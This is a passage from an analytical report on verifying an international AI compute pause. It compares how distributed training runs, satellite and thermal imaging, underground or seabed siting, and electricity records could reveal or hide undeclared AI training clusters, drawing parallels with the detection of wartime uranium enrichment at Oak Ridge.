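Small sites have little memory, so a dispersed run tends to train too small a model on too much data. The last column adjusts for this. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh when the excess data is moderate, because developers often choose a smaller model that is cheaper to use. At 10²⁶ FLOP, though, the excess is about fiftyfold.

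The table supports only a narrower version of Rahman's conclusion that dispersed training could pass every existing or proposed compute threshold and match current frontier models. The largest published case is 10²⁶ FLOP, below the 10²⁷ FLOP at which Miotti and Aguirre propose bans. The resulting model would be about as good as one trained on a single site with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and about a twenty-fourth of its estimate for Grok 4. Newer methods would make the model better than GPT-4, but it would still be well behind the frontier.

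A tenfold increase in training compute, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, multiplies the hardware cost by more than 120 because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. The larger run would take about 4,700 sites and 75,000 H100s. Rahman adds that the cost rises much less steeply if each site can be bigger, so a low registration threshold makes evasion more expensive.

The simulator's main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Rahman extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to up to 250 times as many copies. One less favourable assumption about compression cuts the useful computing of a 2,000-site network almost in half. He also assumes the developer has tens of trillions of words and word fragments to train on, more than anyone has assembled from the open web.

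One later test went better than the simulator had predicted. Developers trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, over the internet using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The run spent 94.5 percent of its time computing, and the model matched Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, with far fewer training tokens. The run is still the largest published one of its kind, but it used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4.

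In response, MIRI changed its draft to also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), this rule would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and force the developer to use five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of places, and MIRI considers it impossible to be sure that no technician would report the network.

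Rahman rates chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware as the most effective countermeasures. Monitoring internet traffic would probably fail, because most traffic is encrypted and the training would generate less of it than an ordinary household connection can carry.

In the simulation, reducing the bandwidth from 100 to 10 megabits a second raises the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Governments can hardly slow the connections of every home and office, but inspectors could restrict bandwidth inside a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves while restricting their outside links to what they need to answer users' requests. Rahman's results suggest that these limits would have to be very tight to prevent training.

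### Where chips resemble centrifuges

An owner can put a small group of centrifuges or AI chips in an ordinary building and make up for its size by running it longer. Inspectors then have to look for evidence among suppliers and staff instead of looking for a single huge plant.

The energy comparison is much less favourable to someone hiding chips. A modern centrifuge plant uses about 250,000 kilowatt-hours to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and a diffusion plant uses about 12 million. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s uses 79 million kilowatt-hours, over 300 times as much as the centrifuges. Newer chips will reduce that, but the compute needed to train a frontier model keeps rising, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb stays the same. A cluster kept small to avoid detection may finish training a model that others have already surpassed.

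Kemp's argument about centrifuges depends on nearly every country being able to make basic ones domestically. No country can yet make frontier AI chips domestically in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through this narrow supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

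Other differences favour a developer trying to hide. A country that wants ten bombs has to enrich ten times as much uranium as it would for one, but a developer that finishes one model can copy it at almost no cost. A trained model also leaves nothing like the uranium dust that helped inspectors disprove Iraq's cover stories. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and Rahman warns that a regulator who found one small group of chips might still be unable to prove that the group had taken part in a larger training run.

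## Would satellites see an undeclared cluster?

All the electricity that AI chips use turns into heat, which their owner has to release outdoors. A cluster of 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, more than 50 times as much as a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. Satellites are therefore more likely to detect a hidden cluster than a hidden centrifuge plant. How much more likely depends on the size of the cluster and what its owner has done to disguise it.

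### What an analyst looks for

From above, a data centre and a warehouse both look like large buildings with flat, pale roofs, but a data centre can be recognised by the equipment on and around it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for mapping large AI sites describes the cooling units as rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, are smaller boxes in long rows. The substation that connects the site to the grid usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables in the United States, but in China it often has its own building, with only the cables showing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a big building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

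Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, which is enough to see land being cleared and roofs going up. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used them to study sites whose addresses were already known, and found a detectable start of construction at 19 and substantial vegetation loss at 14. Builders of warehouses and shopping centres clear land too, so these images mostly help an analyst decide where to look next. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

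Commercial images cost from about 15 dollars a square kilometre, so covering a country the size of China once would cost at least 140 million dollars. An intelligence agency with its own satellites would not have to pay that, but it would still need people or software to examine the images.

Epoch AI usually has a lead before it looks at satellite images. For example, the New York Times alerted Epoch AI's researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They searched Madison County, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The figure was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. But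 the owners of these sites were not hiding them, and most of the sites are in the United States, so the map is little evidence of how well satellites would find a concealed cluster.

### From fan counts to megawatts

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that his team concentrates on cooling because it is a good clue to power consumption, from which they can estimate computing capacity and cost. An analyst first identifies the type of cooling unit, then counts the units and their fans and measures how big they are. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The next step is

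IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove. To get the site's total power, Epoch AI normally multiplies the IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives the towers a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, and the industry counts 3 gallons a minute as 4.396 kilowatts of cooling, so the permit implies

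144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 211,700 kW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but they describe how much heat the towers could remove, which can be far more than the computers give off. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, the formula converts 210.5 megawatts of cooling into 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power, while Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site averages about 79 megawatts a building. The towers may serve more than one building or include spare capacity. An analyst who knew only the fan count could have overestimated the power of that building's computers by a factor of two or more.

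Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure, although Epoch AI had used the same data to adjust the model. It expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time.

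Misidentifying the type of cooler causes larger errors. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres pose a different problem because they have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips use more power in the same space. Until then, anyone who wants to build a large data centre without visible cooling could copy it.

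Estimating the number of chips from a building's power also requires guessing the type of chip. For a known company, Epoch AI infers the type from what the company was acquiring about three months earlier. A monitor would have no such records for an undeclared cluster. Because the newest chips do much more computing per watt than H100s, a ten-megawatt building might hold 10,000 H100-equivalents or more than 25,000.

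### Announcements and permits checked against pictures

The Federation of American Scientists' study found that satellite images contradicted some of the written information about both sites it examined. On 15 October 2024 Khazna, a data-centre builder, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports this, showing the outline of the site and a line of disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 the company announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that the foundations were unfinished, and in late August the eastern end of the frame still looked incomplete. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

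The start date slipped as well. Khazna first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the end of the first phase, which fits the images much better.

xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs taken from a plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines. A satellite image from 19 October 2025 shows 12, within the limit of 15 permanent turbines that the authorities had approved by then.

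In both cases the analyst already knew where the site was. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellites are much better at tracking construction at a known address than at finding an unknown data centre, since even a very large one may look too generic to identify. Little changes outside a finished building except the vehicles in the car park. Images taken during construction can show the foundations and perhaps how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold, so a monitor who learns of a site late would want to buy old images of it.

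The study also responds to Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. It concedes that no camera can count chips through a roof, but defends satellites as an independent check on visible construction and a source of rough capacity estimates. That evidence might be enough to justify an inspection under a treaty.

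### Where detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic than the Federation about large sites. They hold that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts. Their main evidence is a data-centre classifier (software that sorts examples into categories) that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. They report that, in the available sample, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and the smallest was a university cluster.

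These results do not show how small a data centre this classifier can detect. The largest site it missed was 3.2 megawatts and every site it detected was above 10, with none in between, so its limit could be anywhere in that gap. The four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, because a classifier that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis. They say it demonstrates what is possible without setting a lower limit, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

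Their account does not give the classifier's false-alarm rate, which would matter as much in a search as its miss rate. If software checked a million buildings for one hidden cluster and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have about 1,000 false leads to investigate.

The economics of cooling also support a limit somewhere near 10 megawatts, because cooling towers and large water-cooled plants pay off only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt cluster fits in about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Since 3 percent of several million is still a lot of buildings, the analyst has to look for a large cooling array beside a small building.

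A one-megawatt cluster would use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of a tenth of a megawatt fits in a 12-metre shipping container, cooled by the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's judgements.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Satellites, no concealment | Satellites, active concealment |
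|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Work | Work partly |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Work | Fail |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Fail | Fail |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | Fail | Fail |

Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, which might help detect a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents. But they too see only the outside of a building, and a government can close its airspace to them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners actively conceal their sites, nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They call this range very uncertain.

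The table's power figures assume H100s, so a cluster of 25,000 H100-equivalents built from the newest chips would need only as much cooling as the table lists for 10,000 H100s. Even with H100s, an openly built cluster near the detection limit could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run within a year. Satellites could not detect the tiny, scattered sites in Rahman's simulation.

### What heat images add

Ordinary photographs seldom show whether a cooling unit is running, but thermal images can, as they did for diffusion plants. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone survey of a campus at Vineland on 9 March 2026. One 50-megawatt building was finished, with all its rooftop cooling in place and a reported start date of October 2025, but thermal images showed that it was not operating.

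A drone has to fly close to its target, so monitoring a closed country would depend on satellites. The rule that Zhang and von Hippel applied to enrichment plants gives a rough idea of what older satellites could detect. A 10-megawatt cluster in a 2,000-square-metre building uses 5 kilowatts per square metre, about twice as much as the Portsmouth diffusion plant and more than ten times as much as a centrifuge plant. For Landsat-7 to register the building, its roof would have to be about 1 to 2 °C warmer than the surroundings. That threshold is low, but a factory roof or a dark roof in the sun could also meet it.

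Newer satellites have much smaller pixels. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, can resolve 3.5 metres in the infrared. The same 2,000-square-metre building would fill about 160 of its pixels, compared with a fifth of a pixel for Landsat-8. An analyst could check whether the warmth came from a row of coolers or from the whole roof. SatVu tells investors in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images will show when a site starts running or misses its date.

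SatVu (2025) released a heat image with 3.5-metre resolution of a data centre at Rockdale, Texas, showing its cooling systems and substations operating. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company. Its machines turn electricity into heat around the clock, much as AI chips do, so a treaty monitor could not tell from the image which kind of machine was inside.

Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking a building's temperature over a day. Chips that run constantly under constant cooling should keep a data centre's temperature within a narrow range, while an office or a single-shift factory warms and cools. The method would need several images a day, including some at night, and would not distinguish a cluster from a smelter or another plant that runs continuously. They rate heat imaging as feasible within a year, but think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

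Heat images have proved useful for checking sites that analysts already suspected. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes an experiment in which analysts used them to confirm that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite and infrared images mainly in combination with inspections of suspect sites. It also proposes adopting the IAEA's practice of checking nuclear facilities against their design plans. In a declared data centre, such checks could uncover hidden rooms, which satellites could not find because the building would already show the outward signs of a data centre.

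### Inside an ordinary factory

To defeat the test for heavy cooling beside a small building, an owner could put the cluster where heavy cooling is normal. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers clusters behind the electricity meter of a larger host, and assumes that the host's average load must be at least five times the cluster's for the extra demand to escape notice. A 20,000-chip cluster drawing about 30 megawatts would therefore need a host that uses at least 150 megawatts.

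A monitor would have trouble finding such a cluster by counting fans. A 30-megawatt cluster would add a fifth to the host's 150 megawatts of heat, which is well within the error of Epoch AI's cooling estimates. Each tower at Omaha can remove about 30 megawatts, so one extra tower of that type might be enough. Comparing images from different dates would probably reveal a new tower, but new cooling equipment at a factory is not suspicious by itself.

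Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge that, of the hiding places they compare, an ordinary industrial building is the easiest to build a cluster in. Trucks can deliver the equipment in normal shipments, staff can come and go without attracting notice, and there is little construction to photograph. A finished cluster there may be easier to detect than one under the sea, but they think the ease of building it compensates.

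### Underground

A mine could also hide a cluster, because digging, spoil heaps and ventilation are normal there. Teague and colleagues imagine an owner installing a cluster with off-grid power in an old mine or a new cavity and passing the construction off as mining or civil engineering. Technicians could repair the machines as easily as in any building.

Rock hides an underground cluster's building and roof, but the heat still has to come out. Iran's centrifuges at Fordow gave off little heat, whereas a cluster of 100,000 H100s would release enough to warm 90 million gallons of water a day by 8 °C. That is about two-thirds of the heat K-25's pumps and motors would have released at full design load. The owner would need a river, a lake or large vents to carry the heat away, and an off-grid power supply would add its own exhaust. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would release a tenth as much heat,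 and a working mine might already pump enough water to remove it.

Ground sensors can detect signs of a cluster that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss instruments that pick up noise, vibration from compressors and fans, and electromagnetic emissions from the computers. These instruments have to be close to the site, and owners can damp the vibration, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already use several techniques to detect underground construction. Those would work best while the owner was still digging, so someone who took over an existing cavity would avoid much of the risk of detection.

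Joe Webster speculates in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex in southwest Beijing could conceal a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. According to Financial Times reporting he cites, the complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. He argues that its official purpose would explain the tight security, and that a nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat.

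Webster found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there in what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He adds that a government committed to a secret programme would try to hide the evidence. That would be equally true at any closed military site, so it gives no reason to suspect this one. The lake would probably not hide the heat either. Teague and colleagues calculated that 150 megawatts released into calm water would warm the surface by at least 0.7 °C, and by as much as 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm upper layer does not mix with the water below.

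### On the seabed

Companies have put computers under the sea because the water cools them cheaply. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder, 36 metres down off Scotland's Orkney islands, from June 2018 to July 2020. The servers' failure rate was under one percent, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan.

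These installations are far smaller than a frontier cluster. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 to 200 megawatts underwater and fill 75 to 100 two-megawatt pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Nobody has verifiably run a fully submerged pod that large. Cooling would still be manageable, and so would power, since submarine cables routinely carry a gigawatt.

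Once the pods were running, a satellite would probably not detect their heat. The sea's surface temperature varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in calm ocean basins, so the warming has to exceed that to stand out. Teague and colleagues took the case most favourable to a monitor, 200 megawatts from a cluster only 100 metres wide, with the heat mixing through only the top 10 metres of water. The current needed to keep the warming down to 0.3 °C is

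v = 200 MW ÷ (4.0 × 10⁶ J/m³K × 0.3 K × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 m/s

where the first number in the brackets is the heat capacity of seawater. Coastal currents usually run well above that speed. Satellites have tracked warm water for 100 kilometres from a South Korean nuclear power station, but that station has a capacity of 5,900 megawatts and discharges its water at the surface. HotSat-2 would not help much, because its sensor works in an infrared band that cannot give absolute sea temperatures.

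Sound travels further. The pods' transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate the combined source at 127 to 147 decibels on the underwater scale, less than the 156 decibels of an offshore wind turbine. Sound loses about 15 × log₁₀ r decibels over r metres in shallow water, so a sensor could detect the hum at 3 to 60 kilometres if it has to remain above a background of 75 decibels. Because losses at the sea floor shorten the longer distances, Teague and colleagues use 5 to 20 kilometres as a working range.

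That is inside most countries' territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so a monitor would need the host's permission or have to plant sensors covertly. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies. A sensor could show that something electrical was there, but proving it was a data centre would probably take an underwater vehicle with sonar, which an alert navy could notice.

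A monitor would have a better chance of detecting the cluster during construction. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables of the necessary size. Commercial ships carry transponders that report their positions, and radar satellites can find ships that have switched theirs off. Building large pressure-resistant hulls requires the same skills as building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do, and satellites can photograph their shipyards. An owner could avoid this scrutiny by finishing the work before a treaty took effect or by presenting it as an ordinary cable project.

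The shipyards may be less of a bottleneck than the cable ships. The American company Subsea Cloud has proposed pods filled with fluid at the same pressure as the surrounding sea, so the walls don't have to resist the full weight of the water. If that design worked at scale, ordinary factories might make the pods. Teague and colleagues found no independent confirmation that any of the company's pods is operating, but they expect heavy investment could spread hull-making to more yards even without this design.

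Maintenance is the largest obstacle to hiding a cluster underwater. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Software can deal with many of these, but others require someone to reseat a connector or clean an optical fibre. Natick's operators left failed servers switched off until they raised the whole cylinder. An owner who did the same would need a great deal of spare equipment and would still lose time. Teague and colleagues think only a well-funded state that cared more about secrecy than cost would accept this. An owner who wanted to replace failed equipment during the run would have to keep sending ships to raise the pods, and satellites could photograph the ships each time.

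## Would its electricity use give it away?

An owner who hides a cluster from satellites still has to power it. With cooling, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, nearly all of it around the clock, and any power company would notice a new customer of that size. Oak Ridge was such a customer in 1945, and the people who sold the Army its electricity knew how much the site used but not what the electricity was for.

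### K-25's power station

K-25's pumps ran on thousands of electric motors. Manhattan District engineers expected that a power cut of more than a small fraction of a second would shut down the whole plant, and that operators would then need several days to return the cascade to a steady state. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that ran the region's dams and power stations, believed it could supply the entire reservation. But the planners were uneasy about relying on one supplier, whose lines a saboteur could cut, so they gave K-25 its own power station.

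The engineers did not yet know how fast the plant's compressors would have to turn, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*, and the station also let them put off deciding. A motor's speed depends on the frequency of its current, and American utilities supply only 60 hertz (cycles per second). The new station could generate at any frequency from 45 to 65 hertz, and also at 120. In the end, all but one section of the plant could run at 60 hertz.

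The Army started building K-25's power station before any other part of the plant. According to OSTI's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, a Department of Energy history, it did so partly because generating equipment took so long to obtain, and partly because it could sell the station to TVA if gaseous diffusion failed. To get the fourteen turbine generators, Groves had to use the project's wartime priority to overrule Julius Krug, the official in charge of war utilities. Together they could produce 238 megawatts, compared with 132 for TVA's nearby Norris Dam. The first was in service by April 1944, eleven months before K-25 began production.

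The current travelled two miles underground from the power station to the main building, through 13 conduits. The Army buried the cables to protect them from sabotage. An aerial photograph would have shown the station and its yard for 250,000 tons of coal, but not the cables to the plant.

K-25 never became independent of the grid. In the autumn of 1944 TVA built a high-voltage line to the site from Fort Loudoun Dam, because the S-50 plant needed so much steam from the K-25 power station that it would have cut the turbines' output. The Manhattan District and TVA also agreed that TVA could take any surplus electricity from the station and credit it against the Army's bill. By 1960 TVA was supplying much of the site's electricity, and the operators removed the station's boilers and turbines by 1967.

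### Did Oak Ridge use a seventh of the nation's electricity?

Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District, wrote in his 1987 autobiography that Oak Ridge at full operation used one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. Atomic Archive's history of the project has the same figure, and so does a sign described in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*.

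The figure is far too high. The physicist Cameron Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, compared it with government statistics. Between 1943 and 1945 the country generated an average of 272.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 22.7 billion a month. Oak Ridge's use peaked in August 1945, when all its plants and the town together consumed about 200 million. The share was

200 million ÷ 22,700 million ≈ 0.9 percent

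A 2011 conference abstract, *Correcting a Persistent Manhattan Project Statistical Error*, had already challenged the claim using the same kinds of record. The claim also can't be right because one-seventh of the country's electricity would have been about 4,450 megawatts around the clock, and TVA's entire generating capacity at the end of the war was 2,507 megawatts. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of TVA's capacity. The reservation's lines and substations could deliver 310 megawatts, about one-eighth of that capacity.

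K-25 accounted for only part of that, because the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, used most of Oak Ridge's electricity. Reed calculates that Y-12 consumed 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours between November 1943 and July 1945, about 100 times the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb. The Manhattan District estimated that Oak Ridge would need 310 megawatts in December 1945: 200 for Y-12, 80 for the K-25 area, 23 for the town and the rest for smaller plants.

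The 80 megawatts is less than half of K-25's design load of 193. The records contain no explanation for the difference, but the lower number is probably closer to what K-25 used during the war. Demand across the whole reservation did not exceed 298 megawatts in August 1945, which would have left little room for Y-12 and a diffusion plant at full load. Even if K-25's station had run at its full 238 megawatts all year, it would have produced less than 0.8 percent of the nation's electricity.

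### A similar load on a modern grid

Diffusion plants grew much larger after the war. The plant at Paducah, Kentucky, which opened in 1952 and also drew its power from TVA, reached a peak demand of 3,040 megawatts, nearly 16 times K-25's design load. At that demand, its 1984 capacity of 11.3 million SWU a year works out at about 2,360 kilowatt-hours per SWU, almost the same as Portsmouth's. In 1945 a plant that size would have used a tenth of the country's electricity.

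The grid has grown just as much. The United States now generates roughly 4,400 billion kilowatt-hours a year, 16 times the wartime average, so Paducah's peak load would take about the same share today as K-25's design load would have in 1945. China generates at least 10,000 billion. The table compares the wartime loads with those of AI clusters, assuming that each runs all year, or all month for August 1945.

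| Load | Power | Share of national generation |
|---|---|---|
| All of Oak Ridge, August 1945 | 269 MW | 0.9% |
| K-25's power station at full output, 1945 | 238 MW | 0.8% |
| K-25's design load, 1945 | 193 MW | 0.6% |
| AI cluster in the United States today | 150 MW | 0.03% |
| AI cluster in China today | 150 MW | 0.013% |
| Small AI cluster in the United States today | 10 MW | 0.002% |

A 150-megawatt cluster uses about a twentieth of the share of national electricity generation that K-25 did if it is in the United States, and about a fiftieth if it is in China. Even the Abilene site, at about a gigawatt, uses only 0.2 percent of American generation.

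Subtracting ordinary demand from total generation, as CIA economists did for the Urals, cannot reveal shares this small. On today's American grid, an error of 1 percent in the estimate of ordinary demand would be about 5,000 megawatts, enough to power 33 clusters of 150 megawatts each. In China, a 1 percent error would be enough to power 76. The method would have failed in 1945 too, since 1 percent of American generation was about 310 megawatts, more than Oak Ridge was using.

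A cluster stands out much more on its local grid than in national electricity use. A 150-megawatt load uses as much electricity in a year as about 120,000 American households, and the local utility would have to plan for it. Oak Ridge likewise used a far larger share of TVA's electricity than of the country's. The CIA got its best result in the Urals by tracing the lines and substations that fed particular sites, and a monitor looking for an AI cluster would need to work at the same local level.

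Some of the old diffusion sites will soon have such loads again. The Department of Energy is redeveloping Paducah and Portsmouth for AI data centres. General Matter also leased the former Paducah plant in August 2025 for a $1.5 billion enrichment project, and in January 2026 it won a $900 million contract from the department to make reactor fuel more highly enriched than usual. Centrifuges could match Paducah's full 1984 separative capacity on about 65 megawatts, less than half the draw of one 150-megawatt AI cluster. If General Matter uses centrifuges, the data centres could easily be the larger electricity users on the site.

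### Reading the meter

Koopmanschap and Barten describe power monitoring as a search through utility records for loads that are large, continuous and flat. Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night, but AI chips in a training run work around the clock. The usual measure of flatness is the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. Bills for large customers commonly record both the energy used in a month and the highest demand, so a monitor can calculate it without hourly data. For Oak Ridge in August 1945, which had 744 hours, it was

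200,000,000 kWh ÷ (298,000 kW × 744 h) ≈ 0.90

An ordinary town's figure would have been much lower. Anyone with TVA's data for the reservation could have concluded that some industrial process there ran continuously.

However, an owner could disguise a flat load fairly cheaply. Suppose a 10-megawatt cluster drew 15 megawatts from the grid for twelve hours during the day and 5 megawatts for twelve hours at night, with batteries making up the difference. Its electricity records would look like those of a factory that is busiest by day. The batteries would have to store 60,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost 12 million dollars at 200 dollars per kilowatt-hour. The chips would cost about 500 million dollars at the price Rahman assumes, so the batteries would add less than 3 percent to that cost.

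Batteries cannot hide total energy use, so a better test might be to compare a customer's consumption with the size of its building. A 10-megawatt cluster in a small building would use far more electricity per square metre than an ordinary office or warehouse. Inspectors would need the address of every large meter, and a shell company could still lease a bigger building than it needed to lower its use per square metre. Even so, inspectors would have reason to visit a warehouse that used as much electricity as 8,000 homes.

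Power records might also help inspectors check declared data centres. Scher and Thiergart consider whether an inspector could tell from power use alone what AI chips are doing, such as training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. They think this would be difficult if a government were trying to cheat. It might work if the owner gave inspectors temporary access to the code, so that they could record the power use of each known kind of work and compare it with later readings.

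### The lookalikes

Many other customers have large, flat loads. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated, with 70 percent confidence, that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts. They thought this was probably an undercount, because their data missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for their own use. Construction since then must have raised the number considerably.

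Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, as much as 68 clusters of 150 megawatts. The average mine is 75 megawatts and the largest reach 500. Load factor, power per square metre and heat images would not distinguish a mine from a cluster. Many miners switch off for a few hours when electricity prices peak. The owner of a training run would be reluctant to do this, but could accept the lost hours to pass for a miner.

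Koopmanschap and Barten add aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital and university campuses. A monitor could quickly rule out many of these. A smelter, for example, takes in shiploads of ore and sends out metal. A cluster that shares its power supply with a legitimate site, such as one behind the meter of a much larger factory, would be harder to identify.

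The number of sites with similar electricity use grows quickly as the cluster shrinks. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. A cluster of about 1,000 H100s draws one megawatt, similar to a cold store, a telephone exchange, a hotel or a big supermarket. At a tenth of a megawatt, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers, and Koopmanschap and Barten see nothing in the power records that would distinguish a cluster from the rest.

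They rate power monitoring as effective for clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, partly effective for 10,000 and 1,000, and ineffective for 100. Those ratings assume the owner is not trying to hide the cluster. If the owner is hiding it, they expect monitoring to be only partly effective at 100,000 and to fail at the smaller sizes. Satellites fail completely at 1,000 even without concealment, so power records could extend the search to somewhat smaller sites, though there would be thousands of buildings to check.

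### Whose records they are

A foreign monitor can photograph a country by satellite without its permission, but can see utility records only if the utility or its government shares them. The records also cover only metered electricity. In the United States, thousands of utilities hold the data, while in China two state-owned companies run most of the grid. China's records would therefore be easier to collect, but a government hiding a cluster would also control the companies reporting on it.

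TVA treated the Oak Ridge reservation as a single customer and billed the Army for all its electricity together, and an Army office divided the power among the plants and the town. The bill under one contract was 623,267 dollars for August 1945. Another War Department contract with TVA supplied light to one farmhouse, at a total cost of 35.80 dollars. Neither bill showed what the electricity was for. According to TVA's account of its wartime work, its chairman did not know what Oak Ridge's power was for until August 1945.

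The demand may also have seemed less strange to TVA's staff than it does now. In its history, TVA first discusses aluminium for aircraft, then describes the secret project as the second of its critically important wartime customers. TVA's capacity grew by about 1,000 megawatts between November 1942 and August 1945, and the aluminium industry's needs gave outsiders a good explanation for new dams.

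An agreement could require each government to list every customer above a certain demand, with its address and load factor. To check that the list was complete, inspectors could compare the power entering a substation with the sum of the meters it feeds. Lines and transformers normally lose several percent of the electricity, so the totals never match exactly. At a substation supplying 500 megawatts, losses of 5 percent come to 25 megawatts. A utility willing to falsify its records might pass off a 10-megawatt cluster as unusually high losses, but it could hardly do that with a 150-megawatt cluster.

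Without records, a monitor would have to rely on what is visible from outside, such as new substations and high-voltage lines. These are useful for detecting a large cluster but much less so for a small one, which could use a closed factory's existing grid connection.

### Generating power on site

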